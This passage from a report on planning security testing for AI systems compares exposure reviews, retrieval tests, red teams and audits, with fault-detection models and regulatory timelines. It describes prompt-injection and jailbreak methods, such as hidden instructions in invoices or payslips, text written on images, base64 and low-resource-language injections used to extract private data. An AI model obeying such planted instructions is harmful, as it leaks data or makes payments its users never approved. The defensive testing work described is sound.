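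The United States has also been developing more detailed security controls for AI. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to computer systems in general, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project got its current name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

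The overlays remain unfinished. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By October 2026 the project's page offered a concept paper and an outline of the predictive AI overlay, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026). The predictive AI overlay would suit the stroke software. The bank's agent would need the overlay for single agents. Even a finished overlay would mainly help an organisation choose its controls, and someone would still have to test whether they worked.

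#### Duties on suppliers

Both organisations depend on suppliers that they cannot fully inspect. Under DORA, a bank's contract for services behind a critical function must oblige the supplier to cooperate with a threat-led penetration test. Banks that share a supplier can also arrange a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. But the bank keeps full responsibility for what it outsources, as Buch reminded chief executives, so it cannot answer a supervisor's question by saying that the model company is responsible.

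The AI Act also puts some duties on suppliers. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must run adversarial tests on them, but those tests do not cover the bank's prompts, documents or permissions. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its provider the information and technical access it needs. Those who publish free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. If the bank reached its model through a free gateway like LiteLLM, it might have no right to this help from its developers.

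US device rules require the device maker to record its suppliers' components and plan for replacing them if support ends. A software bill of materials (SBOM) would have let a hospital check quickly whether a device contained one of the malicious LiteLLM releases. It is less useful for a model that a supplier hosts and updates, because the model's behaviour could change while its SBOM entry stayed the same.

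#### Evidence that is out of date when filed

A TLPT produces good evidence, but it could easily take 60 weeks, not counting the time the authority needs for approvals. The bank has up to six months after the authority's notification to submit its scope. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, and the attack lasts at least 12. The defenders then have up to ten weeks to write their report and replay the attack. Once the authority has accepted the reports, the bank has eight weeks to file its summary and repair plan.

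An attack on the credit agent in the first week of testing might therefore be 30 weeks old when the bank files the results. If the bank replaced the model in the meantime, the attack's success rate would apply to an agent the bank no longer used. The findings about logins and permissions could still be valid, and so could those about loan officers who approved whatever the agent recommended.

The device maker has a similar problem. Its penetration test might finish in January and its application might go to the FDA in April. If someone publishes a flaw in the scan library in June, the evidence will be incomplete before the agency decides. The law accounts for this by requiring a plan for new vulnerabilities and timely patches. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that match the risk, such as yearly.

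Both organisations could make old evidence easier to judge by recording the exact versions of the model, system prompt, tools and document index with every result. When they file a report, they could add a page listing what has changed since the test and which findings they have rechecked.

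## How much a second engagement adds

A bank can satisfy a rule on yearly testing by hiring similar testers every year, who may then miss the same faults. How much a second engagement adds depends on how good its method is and on whether it tends to miss the same faults as the first. A model from software engineering makes this precise. Nobody has the figures it needs for AI systems, but it still helps an organisation choose between engagements and judge sellers' claims about them.

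### The combined-detection model

The model comes from Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. It starts from the idea that any method finds some faults easily and others hardly ever. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that method A misses a particular fault *x*, and *b*(*x*) the probability that method B misses it. If the two teams work separately, the probability that both miss that fault is *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaging this over all the faults the system might contain, with common faults counting for more, gives the probability that both methods miss a randomly chosen fault:

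P(both miss) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

E[*a*] and E[*b*] are the average miss rates of A and B. The chance that both miss a fault would be the product of these rates if B were equally likely to miss a fault whether or not A missed it. Usually B isn't, and the covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), corrects for that. It is positive if the faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

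If a team repeats method A, the covariance becomes the variance of *a*, which cannot be negative. A second run therefore never does better than the product predicts, and it does worse unless every fault is equally hard to find, because the first run has already found most of the easy ones. If a method cannot detect a fault, its miss rate for that fault is 1 however often the team repeats it, which is why Yang and colleagues hold that no amount of extra work makes up for the wrong kind of evidence.

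Littlewood and colleagues also prove that if two runs of method A would leave as many faults as two runs of method B, one run of each leaves fewer, provided the methods' miss rates differ. The proof doesn't cover cases where one method is stronger, and running the stronger one twice may then be better.

### An example with two methods

Suppose the lettings agency's assistant has 100 faults. Half are services that outsiders can reach, and half are documents that lost their permissions when the software indexed them. The miss rates below are invented.

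| Type of fault | Exposure review misses | Retrieval test misses | Both miss | Two exposure reviews miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed service | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Lost permission | 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 9% | 41% |

An exposure review and a retrieval test each miss half the faults on average, so together they would miss 25% if their misses were independent. The covariance between their miss rates is −16 percentage points, which lowers the figure to 9%. For two exposure reviews, the variance adds 16 points and raises it to 41%. Of 100 faults, the first review would therefore leave 50, of which a retrieval test would find 41 and a second review only nine.

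Now suppose there are also 50 keys that staff leaked and never cancelled, and that each method misses 90% of them. If 81% of the keys escape both methods, the share of all faults that both miss rises from 9% to 33%. The covariance is still negative, at about −7 points. A buyer could therefore choose two methods that complement each other well and still be left with a third of the faults undetected, most of them leaked keys.

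A process audit that found 90% of the leaked keys but only 10% of everything else would cut the remaining share from 33% to about 8%. Another exposure review would cut it only to 27%.

### The railway signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half of them to check code and the other half to test how programs behaved. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. They looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs.

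Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 28% of testers and 81% of checkers missed another. The figures for pairs in the table were calculated from these individual results.

| Share of faults missed | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
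| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, assuming independence | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, using the covariance | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even though checking was the better single method. On the first program it did best despite a slightly positive covariance, so two methods can be worth combining even when they share some blind spots.

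This evidence is modest because it comes from students and sixteen planted faults. The experimenters also chose faults that either method could in principle detect, whereas a retrieval test cannot find an unapproved prompt change that happens to be harmless. Mixing methods could therefore help more in this field's engagements than it helped the students.

The better method also depends on the mix of faults. Checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved train routes, and testers missed 29%. Of the remaining faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Checking missed fewer faults overall because only a quarter of the planted faults involved routes. If half had, testing would have been the better single method. An organisation therefore cannot safely copy another's choice of engagements unless it expects similar faults.

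### Estimating what remains from the overlap

If two teams examine the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many faults neither has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team reports 12 faults, the other reports 10, and four appear in both reports. Together the teams have found 18. The second team found four of the first team's 12, or a third. If it also found a third of all the faults in the system, there must be about 30. Chapman's estimator, a standard formula, adjusts this for small numbers:

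(12 + 1) × (10 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 27.6

That makes about 28 faults, of which about 10 remain to be found. The estimate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from the 18 faults already found to about 41. It also depends heavily on which findings count as matches. With five shared findings the estimate would be 23, and with three it would be 35.

Chapman's formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a fault that the first team found as one that it missed. The estimate tends to be too high when the teams use different methods, because they share few findings, and too low when they use similar methods. In the example with 100 faults, the exposure review and the retrieval test would each find 50 but share only nine, and the formula would give about 259 faults. Two exposure reviews would share 41 findings, and the formula would give about 61 faults. They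 would have found 59 between them, so the client would expect about two more faults when 41 remained.

Underestimating is the more dangerous mistake, because a client may take close agreement between two similar teams as a sign that the work is finished. Treating an estimate from similar teams as a minimum is safer. Even an estimate from different teams provides little information about faults that neither team could have detected, such as most of the leaked keys.

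The teams also have to work without seeing each other's findings. This conflicts with the linked audits described earlier, in which one team builds on another's results. The agency could get some of the benefits of both approaches by having the second team work alone for the first few days and then giving it the first team's report.

### How much real tests overlap

The best evidence on how much testers' findings overlap comes from an ordinary computer network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack a university network of about 8,000 machines, asking each to work for at least ten hours. Together, the professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The most productive testers found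 13 each, about a quarter of the total.

These testers all did the same kind of test, so a second tester can add a lot even without a new method. The likely reason is that the network was too large for anyone to cover in the time available. On a small assistant with a few documents and one tool, two similar testers would probably overlap more.

The researchers also ran their own AI agent, ARTEMIS, on the same network. Eight of the ten people found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which the agent missed because it could not operate the page properly. The agent broke into an old server that no human had exploited. The humans' browsers refused to load the server's outdated login page, but the agent used a command-line tool that bypassed the problem. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, but only 55% of its reports were valid. The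 agents ran on 2025 models, so these gaps may have closed since. Some of the researchers work at Gray Swan AI, a security firm, and OpenAI helped fund the study.

Repeating an automated test can help as well. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, ran several AI testing agents three times each on three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known flaws. No agent found all of them in one run. Three runs of one agent, Strix, together found nearly twice as many flaws as its average single run, and most of its reports were still correct. PentAGI, another agent using the same language model, accumulated so many false alarms that its combined results scored worse than its average single run on a measure that favours precision. Most of the researchers work at the security firm Ethiack.

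For AI products, the largest comparisons concern skills, packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from a public registry. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Only 0.69% of the whole collection was flagged by all three, partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that the registry rated malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged only 7% of them but did much better on skills rated merely suspicious. The registry's automated ratings used the scanners' results, so they are not an independent check on the scanners. NVIDIA makes SkillSpector and employs some of the researchers.

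Overlap can also look smaller than it is when reviews describe the same finding differently. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated the reports of several scanners into common categories and still found that about 80% of the attack mechanisms were reported by just one scanner each. Some of this disagreement came from wording. For example, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloaded and ran a program, but one reported an unsafe dependency and the other reported remote code execution, so the comparison counted two mechanisms. Missed matches like this also inflate the estimate from Chapman's formula.

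In the same study, each extra scanner added less than the one before. On 386 skills from public marketplaces, one scanner reported 72% of all the mechanisms that any of the four reported. Adding the best second scanner raised this to 92%, a third brought it to 100%, and the fourth added nothing. These percentages count only mechanisms that at least one scanner reported, and the skills may have contained many more.

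#### What all three scanners missed

Finding out what scanners miss requires judging the skills independently. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two people judge a sample of 180 skills from a pool of 276 without seeing the scanners' results. The three scanners caught 61%, 25% and 22% of the skills that deserved a closer look. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, 24% also deserved a closer look.

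These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag and that all three scanners missed about 37 of them, or 35%. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed only 23%. The scanners therefore seem to have tended to miss the same skills, even though they rarely flagged the same ones. This can happen because between a quarter and a half of each scanner's flags were wrong, and scanners that raise different false alarms look complementary when they are not. The sample is small and the pool does not represent the whole registry, so the gap between 35% and 23% could partly be chance. The gap is still a good reason to distrust a seller who offers low overlap as proof that two products work well together.

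Shared assumptions can produce the same effect in red teaming. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) accepts that automated red teams find more than human ones in standard benchmarks, but notes that every benchmark fixes in advance which harms and situations count. If the lettings agency gives a human team and an automated tool the same threat model, and that model leaves out contractors' invoices, neither is likely to test an invoice.

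### Unknown miss rates and unequal harm

Nobody has measured *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) for the four engagements on AI systems. Doing so would require many teams to test the same systems with known faults, as in the railway experiment. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) suggests using a method's average miss rate as a first approximation, but acknowledges that this is coarse. This approximation also removes the covariance, the part of the model that matters most when choosing a second method. For agent skills, *Context Matters* (2026) found no reliable collection of known malicious examples, so it treated scanner results as alerts rather than ground truth.

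Even without numbers, a buyer can use the model by listing the types of fault it fears and judging whether either method would probably find each one. If both would probably miss one type, a third engagement should target it. Attacks that combine harmless-looking weaknesses, like the one on ChatGPT Agent, should be listed as a separate type.

The basic formula also counts every fault equally. Littlewood and colleagues give a second version that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail, and *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) weights faults by what they would cost if nobody found them. These weights can change which second engagement is the better choice. In the two-type example, suppose an exposed service does nine times as much harm as a lost permission. Two exposure reviews would then leave 9% of the total harm,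 the same as one exposure review and one retrieval test. If exposed services were any more harmful than that, repeating the exposure review would be better.

Weighting faults by how often they occur in ordinary use is unreliable for security, because an attacker may look first for a fault that one user in a million would hit by accident. The weight should reflect how easily an attacker could find and use the fault, and how much damage it would do.

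### Findings that nobody repairs

The second version of the model assumes that someone repairs every fault a team finds. Available figures suggest this is far from true for AI systems. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests by Cobalt, a company that sells them. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model systems, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest share for any type of test. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings across all types of test.

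The 38% and the 86% are not strictly comparable, because one describes a pool of findings and the other a typical organisation. Cobalt's customers may also differ from other firms, and Cobalt benefits if AI systems look dangerous. But a low repair rate is plausible, because a customer cannot simply patch a prompt injection and may have to redesign the assistant or wait for the model's supplier to act. Managers may not know how often repairs are late. In the same report, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but 15% of practitioners agreed.

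If the teams miss a share *m* of the faults and the organisation repairs a share *r* of those they find, the share remaining is 1 − *r*(1 − *m*). The table applies this formula to the two-type example, using Cobalt's two figures as illustrations.

| Engagements | Faults remaining if staff repair 38% of findings | If staff repair 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure review | 81% | 57% |
| Exposure review and retrieval test | 65% | 22% |

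At the lower repair rate, even a nearly ideal second engagement removes only 16% of the original faults. Raising the repair rate to 86% after a single review would remove 24%. An agency with a long list of open findings should therefore usually pay for repairs before a second engagement, unless it suspects there is a fault worse than any on the list.

A process audit also has value that the combined-detection model leaves out. It may find few technical faults, but if it reveals that nobody is responsible for closing findings and the agency appoints someone, every other engagement becomes more useful. At LiteLLM, another technical test that reported the leaked key would have helped only if it had led someone to cancel the key.

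## Which engagement comes first, and when to repeat it

The order of engagements matters because the second team can use what the first one learned, staff can repair faults in between, and a fault in a live system can do harm until someone finds it. The combined-detection model alone gives no reason to prefer one order, since two teams that work separately miss the same share of faults whichever starts.

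The usual advice is to work in this order:

1. List the system's components and review their exposure.
2. Repair the serious faults.
3. Run retrieval-specific tests if the system fetches documents.
4. Send in a focused red team.
5. Retest the repairs.

The order rests on three premises, each partly right: later work needs the map that the exposure review produces, cheap methods should clear the simple faults first, and testers learn more from a realistic attack after the basic faults are fixed.

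### A seller's version and OWASP's

LevelBlue sells security testing, and its *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* describes the usual order as an "architecture-led" penetration test followed by a "threat-led" red team, both of which it offers. The penetration test starts from diagrams, component lists and a walkthrough with the engineers, and looks for places where the system could fail. It covers an exposure review and much of a retrieval-specific test. The red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as stealing data through a connected file store, and tests whether the client's staff notice the attack.

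For many organisations, LevelBlue recommends an architecture-led test first, then repairs, then a red team once the system can withstand a simulated attack. LevelBlue sells both services, so it benefits from this advice, and it gives no results from clients who chose a different order. More usefully, it warns that testers who work through a checklist may never learn how the particular system can fail, and that showing off one clever jailbreak may leave the engineers with nothing to repair.

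The blueprint in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* seems to give a different order. It has four phases:

| Phase | What testers examine |
|---|---|
| Model | The model alone, including its origin and its resistance to jailbreaks |
| Implementation | Guardrails, access controls and the documents used for retrieval |
| System | Infrastructure, suppliers' components and connections to other software |
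| Runtime | How people, agents and business processes behave in use |

Testers can reuse results from one phase in the next, for example by trying an attack that worked on the bare model against the finished product. But a team that followed the phases in order at McKinsey would have started with the language model and might not have reached the database flaw until the third phase. OWASP notes that the phases need not run in sequence and ties them to stages in a system's life. The blueprint therefore works better as a list of what to cover than as a timetable. An organisation that rents its model can usually start with the system phase, because the model's supplier has already done much of the first phase's work.

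### Does later work need a map?

A red team can start without an inventory of the system, as attackers do, but it will need longer to find out how the system works. If a good inventory cut that work from three days to one in a ten-day engagement, the client would get nine days of attacks instead of seven. The eight-phase manual that OWASP released in 2026 also puts mapping the system early. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system before they attack any of them.

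A map also helps the client choose the scope. A client who had seen Lilli's list of endpoints would have been less likely to limit a red team to the chat window.

However, testers who are given a map may not look beyond it. If LiteLLM's inventory had left out the experimental platform, testers who relied on that inventory might never have examined the platform. Severity ratings can also mislead a red team, which may not try to exploit a flaw rated "low". CAISI's specialists initially dismissed the two flaws that they later used in their attack on ChatGPT Agent.

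A client can reduce this risk by keeping some testers uninformed at first. In a team of three, two might receive the inventory and the list of known faults, without the ratings, while the third gets only what an outsider could discover. After two days they share everything. The third tester will spend some of that time rediscovering known facts, but anything new they find shows what the map left out. In a five-day test by one person, starting uninformed would probably take too much of the available time. The client could instead provide the full map and reserve the last half-day to look for anything that isn't on it.

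Keeping all the testers uninformed throughout is harder to justify. OWASP suggests that they may learn more by starting with some inside knowledge when a model is deeply built into a business process.

### Should cheap checks go first?

The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells teams to automate the search for basic flaws, such as SQL injection, as much as possible, and to search by hand for flaws that a more advanced attacker might exploit. This division makes sense because specialists should not spend their time finding basic flaws, such as a database with no password. OWASP goes further and considers AI red teaming of "limited value" in an organisation that has not established secure software development.

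Inexpensive checks for simple faults may miss some of them. NCSC warns that automated scanning cannot match the breadth and depth of manual work such as penetration testing. Scanners missed Lilli's flaw, for example. A clean scan may also lead a manager to postpone the red team.

Like conventional checks, some adversarial tests are cheap. In an afternoon, a tester can upload an invoice with a harmless hidden instruction and see whether the lettings agency's assistant follows it. The agency could add a few such attempts to the exposure review instead of waiting months for a full retrieval test. The cheapest-sufficient-method rule is for choosing a method for each question, so it gives no reason to leave a question until last because only a red team can answer it.

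### Do red teams learn more after repairs?

A red team that gets in through an open administration page may never try less obvious routes, and the client will have paid specialist rates for something a scan would have found. Repairing the page before the engagement forces the testers to look for another way in.

Repairs can take a long time, though. Cobalt's figures suggest that many findings in AI systems stay open, so a client that waits until every finding is fixed may never run the red team. Before the red team starts, the client only needs to fix the faults that would give testers an easy route to the chosen harm.

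Another option is an assumed-breach test, in which the client gives the testers a foothold and asks what they can do with it. At the agency, they might start with a clerk's account and an invoice already in the index. They would learn little about how to get in, but the unrepaired page would no longer distract them. The results might also speed up repairs, because a director who has ignored a list of forty findings may take a demonstration more seriously if the testers obtain a tenant's bank details.

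Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* recommends starting even earlier, before the system is complete, and continuing afterwards. An early exercise is most useful while the design is easy to change. If testers show that a planned email tool would let contractors extract tenants' data, the agency can restrict the tool before anyone builds it. The finished assistant still needs its own test because a prototype's results may not apply to it.

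### When a live system needs a red team at once

LevelBlue makes an exception to its own order for systems that are already critical to the business, open to customers or connected to sensitive systems. For these, it suggests that the threat-led test may be more valuable.

A simple calculation shows when this exception applies. Suppose engagement A takes *t*ₐ weeks, including repairs, and removes faults that cause an expected loss of *h*ₐ a week while the system is live. Engagement B takes *t*ᵦ weeks and removes different faults, with an expected loss of *h*ᵦ a week. If A goes first, the loss by the end of both is

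*h*ₐ*t*ₐ + *h*ᵦ(*t*ₐ + *t*ᵦ)

The formula for starting with B is the same with the letters exchanged. Comparing the two shows that A should go first if *h*ₐ/*t*ₐ is larger than *h*ᵦ/*t*ᵦ, so the organisation should start with whichever engagement removes more expected loss for each week it takes.

In this invented example, the exposure review takes two weeks and removes faults that cost £300 a week, while the red team takes six weeks.

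| Weekly loss from faults only the red team would find | Total loss if the review goes first | Total loss if the red team goes first |
|---|---|---|
| £600 | £5,400 | £6,000 |
| £1,200 | £10,200 | £9,600 |

The red team should go first once the faults it would find cost more than £900 a week. Nobody knows these sums in advance, but an organisation can often judge whether one danger is several times larger than another. Faults in an agent that can pay strangers may well exceed that threshold, while faults in a search page for office rules probably won't. Before launch, neither set of faults causes any loss, so the organisation can choose the order that makes the work easiest. The usual order therefore suits new systems better than live ones.

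The calculation assumes that the two engagements cannot run at the same time and that staff repair everything the testers find. It also leaves out a quicker remedy, switching off the dangerous feature. If the agency can manage without automatic payments for two months, it should suspend them and follow the usual order.

Even an urgent red team needs about a day of preparation. Someone has to list what the agent can reach, decide who may stop the test and set up the dedicated monitoring that AISI's July 2026 test lacked.

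### Process work at both ends

A short process audit is useful at the start, although process audits often come last, as a check on everything else. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to begin by identifying every AI system they run and rating each one by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. They should also give each system's risks a clear owner. Much of this is process work, and without it the technical testers may test the wrong assistant or report problems to someone who has no authority to fix them.

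At the agency, the opening audit might take one day. The auditor would ask which assistants staff use, who can change them, who will pay for repairs and which harms the director fears most. The red team would use the last answer to set its goal.

The closing audit instead checks whether teams have repaired what the earlier work found. The UK Health Security Agency's development standard, *Penetration testing*, requires teams to track every finding and repair it promptly. An auditor can choose findings from each report and ask for proof of the repair. A successful retest is much better proof than a closed ticket, because someone may have closed the ticket after writing the new code but before installing it. For a leaked key, the proof would be a failed attempt to use the old key, a test LiteLLM could have run in a minute.

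### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team has the most experience with these questions, having completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work, and several are relevant to what to do first.

The team starts with the harm an attack could cause and works backwards to the routes an attacker might take. It asks what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same model is much riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. An organisation should therefore have at least a rough threat model before its exposure review, or the reviewers will not know which of 200 endpoints to examine most closely.

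Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused a typed request for illegal content, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on top of an image. This supports trying simple attacks on the model early.

Old faults also mattered. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal systems. A component scan would probably have flagged the version. This case supports fixing simple faults first, but another operation shows why that is not enough. The team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used a hidden instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the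 script to extract private user data. A reviewer who examined each component separately would probably have missed that route.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also prefer repeated rounds of attack and repair to a single round, partly because a repair can create a new risk. The retest that usually comes last should therefore include a search for new faults around the repair as well as a replay of the old attack. A client with a budget for eight days of red teaming might do better to use five now and three after the repairs than all eight at once.

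These lessons come from one company's account of testing its own products, illustrated with five cases its team chose. Microsoft does not report how many faults it found in the first round versus later ones, and it did not compare different orders. The cases give some support to each premise, but they do not show that the usual order is best.

### Automated and continuous testing

Microsoft's team had too many products to test by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks, sends them to a system and scores the replies. People still choose which risks matter and design attacks that cross several parts of a system. They also judge replies on specialist subjects such as medicine, where automated scoring is less reliable.

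Later guidance makes automated tests a routine part of running a system. OWASP recommends assessing live systems weekly or more often, because a model's behaviour can change over time. A simulated attack that should have set off an alert but didn't is also a finding. NeuralTrust reports that under the 2026 manual, each successful attack becomes a regression test, a check that runs automatically whenever developers change the software.

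The main benefit of testing more often is finding changes sooner. A change made at a random time goes untested for six months on average with yearly tests, but only three or four days with weekly ones. If a model update raises an old attack's success rate from zero to 10%, a weekly replay with 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of catching the change in the first week.

Replays test only known attacks. In CAISI's January 2025 experiment, new attacks worked far more often than existing ones, so an agent could have passed weekly replays for a year and still been easy to hijack. Automated tools that generate new attacks reduce this problem, but they still cover only the attack goals that people give them.

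Sellers give sensible advice on how often to test, but they give no figures for how many extra faults continuous testing finds. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* recommends periodic manual tests for systems that rarely change and have little at stake. For systems in between, it adds scheduled retests, and it reserves continuous testing for systems that change often and are highly exposed. The company sells a continuous testing platform but concedes that results pile up if nobody is responsible for acting on them.

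*How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, which Bozdemir wrote for HackerOne, another company that sells testing, gives a similar scale. A simple chatbot needs only an addition to an ordinary penetration test. An assistant with access to sensitive data needs its own penetration test and a red team. Bozdemir recommends red teaming combined with a bug bounty for agents that act through tools, and continuous testing for the most critical systems. On either scale, the lettings agency's document assistant would not need a continuous platform. A saved set of twenty or thirty attacks that the developer runs after each change would probably be enough.

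### What each change should reopen

A yearly test can be out of date within a week if someone replaces the model. UKHSA therefore requires a penetration test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant architectural change. The testing company Appsecco advises red teaming before launch, before changes to high-risk workflows, and after major changes of model or tool. Under these rules, staff still have to decide what counts as "significant" or "major". Agreeing in advance on a table of the specific changes that require a new test avoids disputes over these terms.

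| Change | Reopen first | Extend the work if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Replay of saved attacks, then a short focused red team with new ones | The model reads retrieved documents: repeat the planted-document test |
| System prompt | Replay of saved attacks, and a check that someone approved the edit | The edit removes a rule or allows a new action: add a short red team |
| Tool | Exposure review of what the tool can read, change and send | The tool can send data, spend money or delete files: add a focused red team |
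| Data source | Retrieval-specific test, covering permissions and planted documents | The source needs a new connector or upload form: add an exposure review |
| Permissions | Permission part of the retrieval-specific test | The agent's own account gains rights: add a focused red team |
| Supplier | Exposure review of connections and keys, and a process audit of the supplier's evidence | The supplier runs the model: treat it as a change of model too |
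| Law | Process audit of duties, owners and records | The law demands proof that no existing test provides: commission that test |

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, supports much of this approach. It requires organisations to revisit their threat model and risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting or configuration option, and to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Developers must ensure that every model, application and system they release has been security tested. The standard also recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

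After a change of model, testers may need attacks that were pointless before. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, whereas a larger model may follow them. An agency that moved to a larger model and replayed only its saved attacks would miss this new vulnerability.

Opening a system to new people is also a change, even if nobody edits the software. Under the UK government guidance, teams should have a third party test a service before it enters public beta or uses real user data. A system that moves from a private network to the internet needs a new exposure review for the same reason.

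Staff can use the table only if they know something has changed. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration. The supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the agency should ask for a fixed version and notice of replacements. Small edits can add up, so the agency might decide that ten minor changes to the system prompt, or six months of them, require the same repeat work as one large change.

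### Three calendars with twenty days each

The calendars below show how the order of engagements changes with the system. All the numbers are illustrative. The figures in the table are days of specialist time, and each organisation has 20 for the year. Its own staff or developers make the repairs and replay saved attacks.

| Month | Private RAG assistant, launching in May | Live agent that can send and pay | Regulated credit system, already live |
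|---|---|---|---|
| January | Owners and inventory, 1; exposure review, 4 | Tools, accounts and stop plan, 1; focused red team, 5 | Process audit of duties, limits and owners, 2 |
| February | Repairs | Exposure review, 4 | Exposure review of the agent's own parts, 2 |
| March | Retrieval-specific test, 6 | Retest, 2 | Retrieval-specific test, 3 |
| April | Focused red team, 3 | Planted documents and memory, 2 | Focused red team with hostile payslips, 5 |
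| May | Retest, 1, then launch | | Repairs |
| June | | | Retest, 1 |
| July | | Second red team, 3 | |
| September | Test of revoked access and deleted files, 1 | | |
| November | | | Process audit of repairs and evidence, 4 |
| December | Process audit of repairs and changes, 1 | Process audit of repairs and approvals, 1 | |
| Held back for changes | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

#### The private RAG assistant

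The lettings agency's assistant has no email tool yet and is not live, so the usual order works well. Retrieval tests take seven of the 20 days, because the main dangers are that a clerk could read a personnel letter and that a contractor's invoice could change an answer. The exposure review looks for ways around the assistant, such as an open database page, and checks who can write to the index. The red team's only goal is then to obtain the personnel letter by any route.

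In October the agency connects the repairs inbox, a new data source, so the testers spend two of the three reserve days repeating the permission and planted-document tests on it. They can use the last day to check a fix.

If the agency had only eight days, it should probably drop the separate red team. It could keep the first and last days for process work, and spend two days on the exposure review, three on retrieval tests and one on the retest. It would then know less about combined attacks, but that is a reasonable risk for an assistant that cannot send anything, provided its answers cannot carry data out through links.

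#### The agent that can send and pay

Now suppose the agency's assistant already emails contractors and pays them every Friday, and the agency cannot suspend payments for long. A hijacked payment could cost more in one week than most faults in the document search, so the red team starts in January. The team works with a copy of the bank's website and invented contractors, and spends five days trying to make the assistant pay an unapproved account.

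The exposure review follows in February and uses what the red team learned. If an invoice led to a false payment, the reviewers look first for every other way that a contractor's text can reach the agent. They also examine the routes the red team did not need to use. In March, testers attack the repairs with the original instructions and reworded versions of them. April's work covers documents and saved notes, since an instruction stored in memory could affect a payment weeks later.

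The July red team includes one tester who has not read January's report. Splitting the eight days of red teaming between two rounds lets the agency find faults that its own repairs introduced.

In May the supplier retires the agent's model. The agency's developer replays the saved attacks on the replacement, and a specialist spends both reserve days writing new ones. If the director then wants to add a second payment tool in October, there will be no reserve days left to test it. The agency should delay the tool or pay for more testing.

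#### The regulated credit system

The calendar for the bank's credit agent has 20 days of work, in addition to the tests the bank must already run at fixed intervals. Those tests cover the servers and the loan website, so the exposure review can focus on the agent's connections, permissions and document store. Process work takes six days, three times as many as in the other calendars, because the bank must protect its applicants and also show a supervisor what it did.

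The January audit determines what the tests must show. Showing that the system meets the bank's 1% limit for hostile payslips takes about 300 attempts without a success, or about 475 if the plan allows one success. Software can run the attempts overnight, so the specialists spend most of their five days writing varied payslips. Ten payslips repeated thirty times would give much weaker evidence than 300 different ones. The retrieval test in March checks whether one applicant's salary can appear in another's assessment.

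The bank plans to replace the model in September. It uses the three reserve days to repeat the payslip tests before the new model handles real applications, even if the next compulsory test is only two months away. In November the auditors match each finding to its repair, its retest and the version of the agent the testers used, so that the bank's file describes the agent in service at that time.
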